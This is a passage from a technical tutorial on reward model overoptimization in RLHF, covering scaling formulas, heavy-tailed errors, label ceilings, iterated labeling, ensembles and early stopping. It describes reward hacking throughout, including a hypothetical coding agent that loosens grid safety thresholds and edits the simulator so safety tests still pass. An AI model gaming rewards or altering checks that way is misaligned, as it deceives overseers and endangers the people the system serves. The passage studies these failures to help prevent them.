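- **Accuracy on held-out prompts.** With 2,000 comparisons the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. The team should judge the result against the ceiling set by rater agreement. Wen and colleagues found that, for the same labeling budget, a test with more responses per prompt predicts policy quality better.
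- **Calibration.** If predictions of 90% come true much less often, rescale the rewards before choosing a KL penalty.
- **Spread.** Score several of the policy's own responses to each prompt. If they nearly tie on most prompts, reinforcement learning will be slow however accurate the ranking is.
- **The highest scores.** Generate many responses per prompt, read the top-scoring ones, and check whether length or formatting alone predicts the score.
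- **A trial of best-of-16.** Have people compare the top-scoring response with a randomly chosen one on 300 prompts, without knowing which is which. If they don't clearly prefer the top scorer, the reward model isn't ready for reinforcement learning.

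## How far to optimize against a fixed reward model

A reward model that passes every check still becomes unreliable if a team optimizes against it for long enough. Stiennon and colleagues found the turning point for one reward model by asking people to judge summaries from a series of policies. Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve with their 6-billion-parameter gold model to find formulas that would predict the turning point. Their models date from 2022 and are small by current standards, but later work on overoptimization still starts from their curves.

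### Two curves that rise and fall

The main experiments used one policy with 1.2 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, separately with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold reward rose and then fell.

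They described the curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning was

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast further optimization erodes the improvement. Each method and each reward model has its own α and β. The starting policy scores zero, and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, so *R* is a gain in standard deviations.

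Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results well up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope at zero is infinite, but the alternatives fit worse. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

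### Where the peaks are

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2β*d*. Setting this to zero gives the peak:

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{KL} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations when *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats. Reaching that point takes about 1,400 draws per prompt.

The curve is flat near its peak. The gain reaches 1.20 at 4 nats (about 150 draws) and falls back to 1.20 at 9 nats (about 22,000 draws). A team unsure of its coefficients should therefore choose a smaller *n*. In this example, best-of-150 gives 96% of the maximum gain with about a tenth of the computing needed to reach the maximum.

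For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log *d*, and the peak is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. Because the ratio of the coefficients is in an exponent, small errors in estimating them can move the peak a lot. If β were 0.36, the peak would be at 35 nats. The same 10% change in β moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. A team that fits the curve to a short reinforcement learning run will therefore locate the peak only roughly. Stopping early loses little here too, since the gain at 10 nats is 95% of the gain at 20.

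### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher and later peaks. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, while β fell as the reward model grew.

More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed no simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model does little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Going over the same data again didn't get a model past this threshold. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results at OpenAI disagreed.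 The invented team's 20,000 comparisons are well above the threshold.

The size of the policy mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only these two sizes. In newer story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, larger policies sometimes peaked much sooner. When the judge reasoned before giving a verdict, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked after about 130 training steps and one with 4 billion after about 320, while two smaller ones were still near their best when training ended at about 460. With judges that answered directly, larger policies reached higher ratings and didn't show this early decline. These peaks are measured in training steps, not nats of KL divergence, so they don't directly contradict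 the earlier finding.

The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given distance from the initial policy, but not a higher gold reward. The gold reward followed the same curve with or without the penalty, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier along it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

KL divergence from the starting policy is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same gain, and it also moved further before quality fell. A policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward, and each of them adds to the KL divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

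### Noise and extremes

For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer "A sponge" scored highest of 10 under a proxy with 12 million parameters. Its proxy reward was 0.23 and its gold reward was 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model's scores are sometimes wrong too, and results for single prompts don't follow the smooth curves that appear in averages.

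Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between proxy and gold reward mainly to two causes. One is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with proxy reward *c*, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

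If noise and quality vary equally, an output that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 points are luck. But an output that scores 5 is still better on average than one that scores 4. This kind of noise makes the gain from optimization smaller than it looks but never makes optimization harmful, so it can't explain why the gold reward falls.

The researchers attribute the fall mostly to the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data, such as answers far longer than any it learned from. They link noise to a lower α and these failures to β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which suggests that they generalize better to unfamiliar outputs.

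### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed noise is harmless partly because extreme values are so rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the noise is heavy-tailed, which makes extreme values more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−*at*), however small *a* is. Incomes and stock-market returns are often heavy-tailed.

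With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while staying almost as close as it likes to the starting policy. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 10. Its KL divergence is only about

$$0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} \approx 0.16 \text{ nats}$$

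If the policy instead produces responses with reward errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gets the same gain of 10 in average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. In both cases, nearly all of its responses are no better or worse than before training. If the proxy reward had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

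A KL penalty therefore can't reliably prevent this failure. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

They tested whether two public reward models give heavy-tailed or light-tailed scores. One model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the other scored 30,000 random strings plus 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normal or otherwise light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence that these reward models don't have easily exploited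 heavy tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

If reward models are light-tailed, the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, so the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. In their example, the reward model judges very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Selecting for the highest scores then favors overrated mediocre responses, and in the limit the true gain is zero. A team that checks only the average error would miss this, because the errors average zero at every level of quality.

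Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it can also erase differences that matter. For example, a capped reward would penalize a trading program's biggest losses equally, however large they were.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality still rises and then falls as optimization continues. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

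In most settings, win rates peaked at a moderate KL divergence and fell at higher divergences. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after only a quarter of the data. Smaller models declined sooner, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fit about equally well.

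The researchers attribute the problem to the fact that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If A and B started out equally likely, a policy that splits its probability evenly between them meets this condition. So does a policy that writes C almost every time and keeps A and B equally likely, even though no rater has seen C. Real preference data covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so training can move probability to unrated ones without increasing the loss.

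The loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was strongly related to the win rate. The team could save several versions of the policy during the single pass through its 20,000 comparisons and have people judge them, instead of assuming the last is the best.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

None of this tells the team how many nats its 20,000 comparisons can support. The square-root law of Aouad and colleagues addresses this question, using a simplified model. The model has a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response a possible answer with probability *p*. Raters compare *M* pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of future prompts. The policy sees the results and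 picks an answer. If its KL divergence from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most *K*, its average gain Δ satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum.

The first half limits what any policy can gain by moving *K* nats. For any quantity *f*, a standard inequality relates its average under the new policy to its behavior under the starting one:

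$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\left[e^{f}\right]$$

Let *f* be *t* times the amount by which the chosen answer's reward exceeds the average, for some positive number *t*. Because rewards are normal, the last term is at most *t*²σ²/2. Dividing by *t* gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every *t*, and the right side is smallest when *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*).

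The second half limits what the policy can learn from the labels. The *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* could answer a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only an average reward from those. Suppose, generously, that it knows the exact reward of every response that raters saw. It still can't do better than to choose the best relevant one, or an unrated one if all of those are below average. Let *Z* be the resulting gain. Since *e*^(*tZ*) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of the corresponding terms for the relevant responses,

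$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tZ}\right] \le (1 + 2pM)\, e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms gives the same expression as in the first half, with log(1 + 2*pM*) in place of *K*. The same choice of *t* then gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can get within a constant factor of this ceiling. Their construction compares every pair in a small set of responses. With 20,000 comparisons, the set would contain 200 responses. When *M* and *K* are large, the guaranteed gain is at least about 71% of the ceiling. Random labeling errors reduce the gain for a given number of comparisons but don't change how it grows.

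If a reward model's noise varies as much as true quality, selecting on its scores gives at most 1/√2 of the gain that perfect scores would. The ceiling drops from σ√(2*K*) to σ√*K*, or σ*d*, which matches the initial slope of α = 1 in the worked example. The ceiling levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the labels. A real policy that keeps optimizing an imperfect reward model can do much worse.

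### What the ceiling means for 20,000 labels

If every rated response could answer every prompt, *p*, the overlap between prompts, would be 1, and the ceiling would be 4.60 standard deviations for 20,000 comparisons and 5.08 for 200,000. This assumption is extreme, since an answer about the president of South Africa doesn't help someone asking for a recipe. The table shows how much the limit depends on *p*. Its second column gives the divergence beyond which 20,000 labels support no further gain, and the third gives the number of draws at which best-of-n reaches that divergence.

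| Overlap *p* | Useful divergence at 20,000 labels | Equivalent best-of-n | Ceiling at 20,000 labels | Ceiling at 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 nats | about 109,000 | 4.60 | 5.08 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 nats | about 1,090 | 3.46 | 4.07 |
| 0.0001 | 1.6 nats | about 12 | 1.79 | 2.73 |

More labels help much more when overlap is low. At *p* = 0.0001, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels raises the ceiling by 52%. Having few labels is therefore a small disadvantage only if the comparisons generalize well across prompts. Only the product *pM* matters, so doubling the overlap helps as much as doubling the number of labels. A team that can't afford more labels could train for a narrower range of tasks, where each comparison is informative about a larger share of the prompts.

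### How well the experiments support it

Aouad and colleagues generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts and paired them off, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt for their 70-billion-parameter gold model to label. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had all 300,000. They tried best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved at any *n*.

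For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √*M* but barely separates √(log *M*) from log *M*. The advantage of √(log *M*) was clearer for the two larger proxies, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters.

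The researchers also generated noisy labels with the Bradley–Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of them, more random error than the agreement figures suggest for human raters. The fits were a little looser, at 95% to 96%, and for the smallest proxy log *M* fit very slightly better than √(log *M*). Because the flips were random, this experiment doesn't test what happens when raters share a bias.

These fits support the shape of the curve but not its height. Each had a free starting level and slope, so they don't show whether the team could gain 4.60 standard deviations. The researchers enlarged the training sets by adding prompts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones. On four prompts that the researchers examined, the gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed. Their tails were longer on the low side than on the high side,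 which probably makes outstanding responses rarer than the theory assumes.

Besides the simulated raters, two limitations matter for a real project. The researchers chose every pair in advance, so the results don't cover a team that picks new comparisons based on earlier answers. They also reweighted a fixed set of responses by their proxy rewards instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning. This reweighting imitates the best policy under a KL penalty, but a trained policy can write responses outside that set, and it also changes in ways unrelated to reward. The limit of log(*pM*) nats may therefore be too strict for reinforcement learning.

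### When more optimization is dangerous

Overoptimized summaries are useless but do little harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers agents that act in the world and are rewarded only for outcomes, regardless of how they achieve them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a very capable agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass, which an incompetent agent could not do.

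They prove a lower bound on how much information a fixed reward must contain about the designer's wishes for full optimization to be safe. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Since the designer can't know beforehand which outcomes will be possible, the reward has to identify safe ones in a huge number of situations. If the first factor is 2.3 bits and no particular outcome is achievable more than one time in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, while the team's 20,000 comparisons contain at most 20,000 bits.

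The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but the extension depends on strong assumptions about which outcomes are achievable. The argument is more worrying for agents with many ways to affect the world than for a model that writes summaries.

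The paper also contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information, there is some reward and some limited amount of optimization that improves on the starting policy. The theorem doesn't give the right amount of optimization. The paper discusses two practical ways to limit it: staying close to a starting policy and stopping early.

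### Choosing where to stop

Stopping too early also forgoes improvement. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with five strengths of KL penalty and got the best results from the weakest. As the penalty coefficient fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating from their gold judge rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which ranks competitors by wins and losses. A team that copied a strong penalty from another project would have missed most of the possible improvement.

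Watching for the decline may work better than fixing a limit in advance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested a method that stops training when a detector finds signs that the policy is exploiting the reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, this method beat training with a KL penalty on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The penalty restricts the policy throughout training, even while the reward model is still reliable. The result differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty and early stopping have the same effect, so whether early stopping works better probably depends on the training setup.

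*EvalStop* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for shared computing clusters, which ends a run when an evaluation score drops a set number of times in a row and keeps the best saved version. In tests where 80% of the jobs used RLHF, the rule caught 99% of the runs that were exploiting their rewards. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of the others, compared with 65% when every run was stopped at a fixed point. The rule needs an evaluation that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes, because the proxy reward itself keeps rising.

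For best-of-n, a team can reduce *n* or select less strictly. Soft best-of-n picks each response with a probability that increases with its score, so an overrated response doesn't always win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, a procedure for setting how strictly to select, and reports that hedging in this way clearly outperforms ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a modest benefit from hedging in a robot control test. With 75 candidate actions, no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

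The invented team can use human raters to estimate where its own policy's quality peaks. It could save six versions of the policy at increasing distances from the start and have raters compare each with the starting policy on 300 prompts. At $1 a comparison this costs $1,800, and each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to find the exact peak but narrow enough to notice a serious decline. If two versions are about equally good, the team should keep the one closer to the start, because the reward model's errors have had less chance to affect it.

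## Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes

If a team stops optimizing early, the policy stays near the outputs people rated, but the team gives up further improvement. To optimize further safely, the team has to keep the reward model accurate on the outputs the policy now produces.

### How a small error becomes a large one

Let *e*(*y*) be the size of the reward model's error on output *y*, ρ the policy whose outputs people rated, and π the policy after optimization. An output that has become ten times as probable counts ten times as much in the new average error, so

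$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\, e(y)\right] \le \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[e]$$

Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as probable, because the response must be among the 16 draws. So if the average error on rated outputs is 0.05, the average error on selected outputs is at most 0.8.

This is a worst case, because almost all the error must fall on the few outputs that selection favors most. If errors are unrelated to the scores, the average error stays at 0.05. But suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is off by 1 on the top-scoring 5% of outputs and perfect on the rest. Best-of-16 picks one of those outputs 56% of the time, so the average error rises to 0.56. Real reward models fall somewhere between these two cases, and selection probably does raise their average error, because overrated outputs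 are more likely to have top scores.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 10% more probable, the ratio for that response is about 190 million, and the bound is useless. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average in place of the maximum. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the same identity gives

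$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right)^2\right]} \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[(\hat r - r^*)^2\right]}$$

where *r̂* is the reward model's score and *r*\* the true reward. The first factor, the coverage coefficient, equals 1 when the policy hasn't moved and is at most about 2.9 for best-of-16. The second is the root-mean-square error on rated outputs. If that is 0.05, the average score is off by at most 0.14. In the example with the bad 5%, the root-mean-square error is 0.22, so the bound is 0.64. Rare, large errors matter much more here than a low average error suggests.

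Tang and colleagues also show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the policy. If a tenth of the rated prompts were about code but half of users' prompts are, the prompt factor is 1.7 before any training. Labeling more code prompts would reduce this factor, but a stronger KL penalty wouldn't. Scoring more of the policy's outputs reduces sampling error but not the error from reward shift. The results are theoretical. A team can't calculate the bound for its own project because it can't measure the error relative to the true reward from preference labels.

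Using the scores more cleverly can't remove the problem entirely. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied methods that draw responses from a fixed policy and choose among them with a flawed reward model. They proved that every such method has cases where it falls short of a good policy by at least a quarter of the same product, computed with the good policy in place of π. If the average squared ratio for the good policy is 400 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05, the shortfall in those cases is at least 0.25.

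### Collecting new comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the policy's new outputs. When labels were collected only at the start, the Pong policies got stuck in endless rallies. In the 2019 summarization work, people preferred the summaries from policies trained with online collection in up to 71% of comparisons with those trained on labels collected only at the start.

Anthropic did this routinely in 2022, updating its chat assistant roughly every week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had found that their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data. They had crowdworkers talk to the latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture.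 Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

They also ran a controlled test of whether fresh labels help more than old ones. They trained two policies, each with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first set of comparisons covered only responses from early models, while the second was split evenly between early models, best-of-n selection and the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set. The test compared only two training runs, but it rules out the simplest explanation, that online collection helps only by adding data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 2 project also improved significantly through repeated collection.

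Fresh labels can still leave a gap if labelers are asked the wrong question. Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the *more* harmful of two responses to expose bad behavior, so the data contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by adding more ordinary requests to the training data, and suggested asking crowdworkers to pick the best response in future.

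*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested different ways to run the rounds. Each of four rounds used 1,000 prompts, with labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when the policy had moved further. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

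Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Using only the latest round's labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, did somewhat worse. By the fourth round the pooled data was four times as large, so its advantage may come as much from its size as from its coverage of older policies. Either way, it makes sense to keep old labels, since the team has already paid for them.

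The most reliable starting point for each round was the original policy. Policies that continued from the previous round's result kept the flaws it had learned, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold score never rose above zero. Starting partway between the original policy and the previous round's result gave steady improvement, but runs that had badly overoptimized still didn't recover.

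### When a reward model can't train a second policy

Restarting is also risky, since some of Ibarz and colleagues' frozen Atari reward models could not train a new policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause using synthetic comparisons on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labeling. Longer training made the first policy run better, but new policies trained from scratch on its finished reward model ran worse.

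This is probably because a policy that improves quickly produces mostly good clips. Its reward model then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learns little about how an untrained policy gets from falling over to running. McKinney and colleagues did not see this trend in their small grid environments, so it may depend on the task.

This helps explain why restarting and pooling work well together. A policy that restarts from the beginning passes through its early behavior again, which the old labels cover. It is also a reason to be careful with a reward model that someone else trained, because good results with its original policy don't show that it can guide another.

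### Reweighting the labels the team already has

If new labels are too expensive, a team can give more weight to the old comparisons that most resemble the policy's current output. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* multiplies the loss for each comparison by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c)\,\pi(y_r)}{\rho(y_c)\,\rho(y_r)}$$

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce the chosen response *y*ᶜ and half as likely to produce the rejected response *y*ʳ, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With enough data, this weighted loss matches the loss on comparisons from the new policy. The method requires knowing each rated response's probability under the policy that wrote it, which rules out most bought or downloaded comparisons.

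Exact weights waste most of a small dataset because a few comparisons dominate. A standard estimate of the effective number of comparisons is the actual number divided by the average squared weight. For best-of-16 that average is about 68, so the invented team's 20,000 comparisons would have an effective number of about 290.

The researchers therefore flattened the weights. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's responses to reference responses. The corrected method ran for three stages.

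| Task and policy | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

These gains on summaries are large and required no new labels, but the weighting probably explains little of them. The researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a comparison 10,000 times as probable under the new policy got less than 1% extra weight. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving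 the reference point. Some of the rest may come from switching to a newly trained reward model whose flaws the policy hasn't yet exploited.

Other methods update the reward model on the policy's new outputs without collecting new human judgments. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the reward model's own scores to sort current responses into good and bad, drops the ambiguous ones and trains on the rest. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing a response, because these differ when the policy is exploiting the reward. One reward model in that paper had learned to give apologies high scores, and training such a model on responses sorted by its own scores would probably reinforce the mistake. In the off-policy experiments, an earlier method that added synthetic labels to the policy's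 outputs did worse than standard reinforcement learning in three of four comparisons.

### Distrusting unfamiliar outputs

A team can also lower the reward for outputs that the reward model is likely to misjudge. It can find these outputs by training several reward models and seeing where their scores diverge. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

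Suppose the five models score one response 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and −1.0, and all five give a second response 1.2. The first response has the higher mean, 1.38. But its minimum is −1.0, and its mean minus half the variance is 0.66, so both cautious rules choose the second response.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, up to *n* = 12,500, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, and ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

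Ensembles handle random label flips better than other kinds of error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results with real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two with different pretraining usually chose different winners in best-of-16. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs therefore worked better than those that shared one. On Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model as judge, the ensembles with different pretraining had a 90% win rate against the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for those with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

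Some errors survived in every ensemble. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, the share rose to about half of the policy's responses. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty about close comparisons, but far from the training data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble removes independent errors, but the ensemble's error converges to whatever bias its members share.

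Pessimism is also possible with one reward model. A KL penalty lets a response's probability grow exponentially with its score. Huang and colleagues penalize the average squared ratio instead, which gives

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1, an extra point of reward adds 10 to the ratio, whereas under a KL penalty it multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. A single overrated response therefore gains much less. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as *n* grew, while their method leveled off. It works by drawing responses and accepting or rejecting them, so it needs no further training.

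### Signs of drift and the price of each remedy

The easiest warning sign to check is a change in the outputs. If responses are much longer than the rated ones, or many more of them are lists, the reward model is scoring text unlike its training data. Another sign is an average score near the top of the range seen in the rated data, as happened with Anthropic's overcautious policies on harmful requests.

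Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the unused model gave lower scores. This check needs no new labels, but each model gets only half the data, and the two can share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model missed some of the decline that a separate language model detected.

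The best way to check the reward model is to have people compare the policy's current outputs, but a drop in accuracy isn't always a bad sign. Anthropic's final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from early models and 67% of comparisons between responses from online policies, partly because better responses are harder to tell apart. A reward model may still be usable if its confidence has fallen in line with its accuracy.

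| Remedy | Extra human labels | Other costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect in rounds | None, if the team saves part of its budget | Delays and retraining | Mistakes that raters share |
| Reweight old labels | None | Retraining, and known probabilities for every rated response | Outputs unlike any that people rated |
| Ensemble of five | None | Five times the scoring cost, and more for separate pretraining | Errors that all members share |
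| Pessimistic selection | None | More draws per prompt, and some good outputs passed over | Overrated outputs that were already common |

The hypothetical team could spend the same $20,000 on 10,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs and 5,000 in each of two later rounds. It can test the old reward model on each new batch before using that batch to train the next one. This checks for drift without buying separate test labels, and with 5,000 comparisons the margin of error on accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points.

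## Choosing which outputs people should rate

A team that collects comparisons in rounds still has to decide which pairs of outputs to send to raters. Developers usually choose the pairs at random. With active selection, they instead estimate where the reward model's predictions are uncertain and collect labels there.
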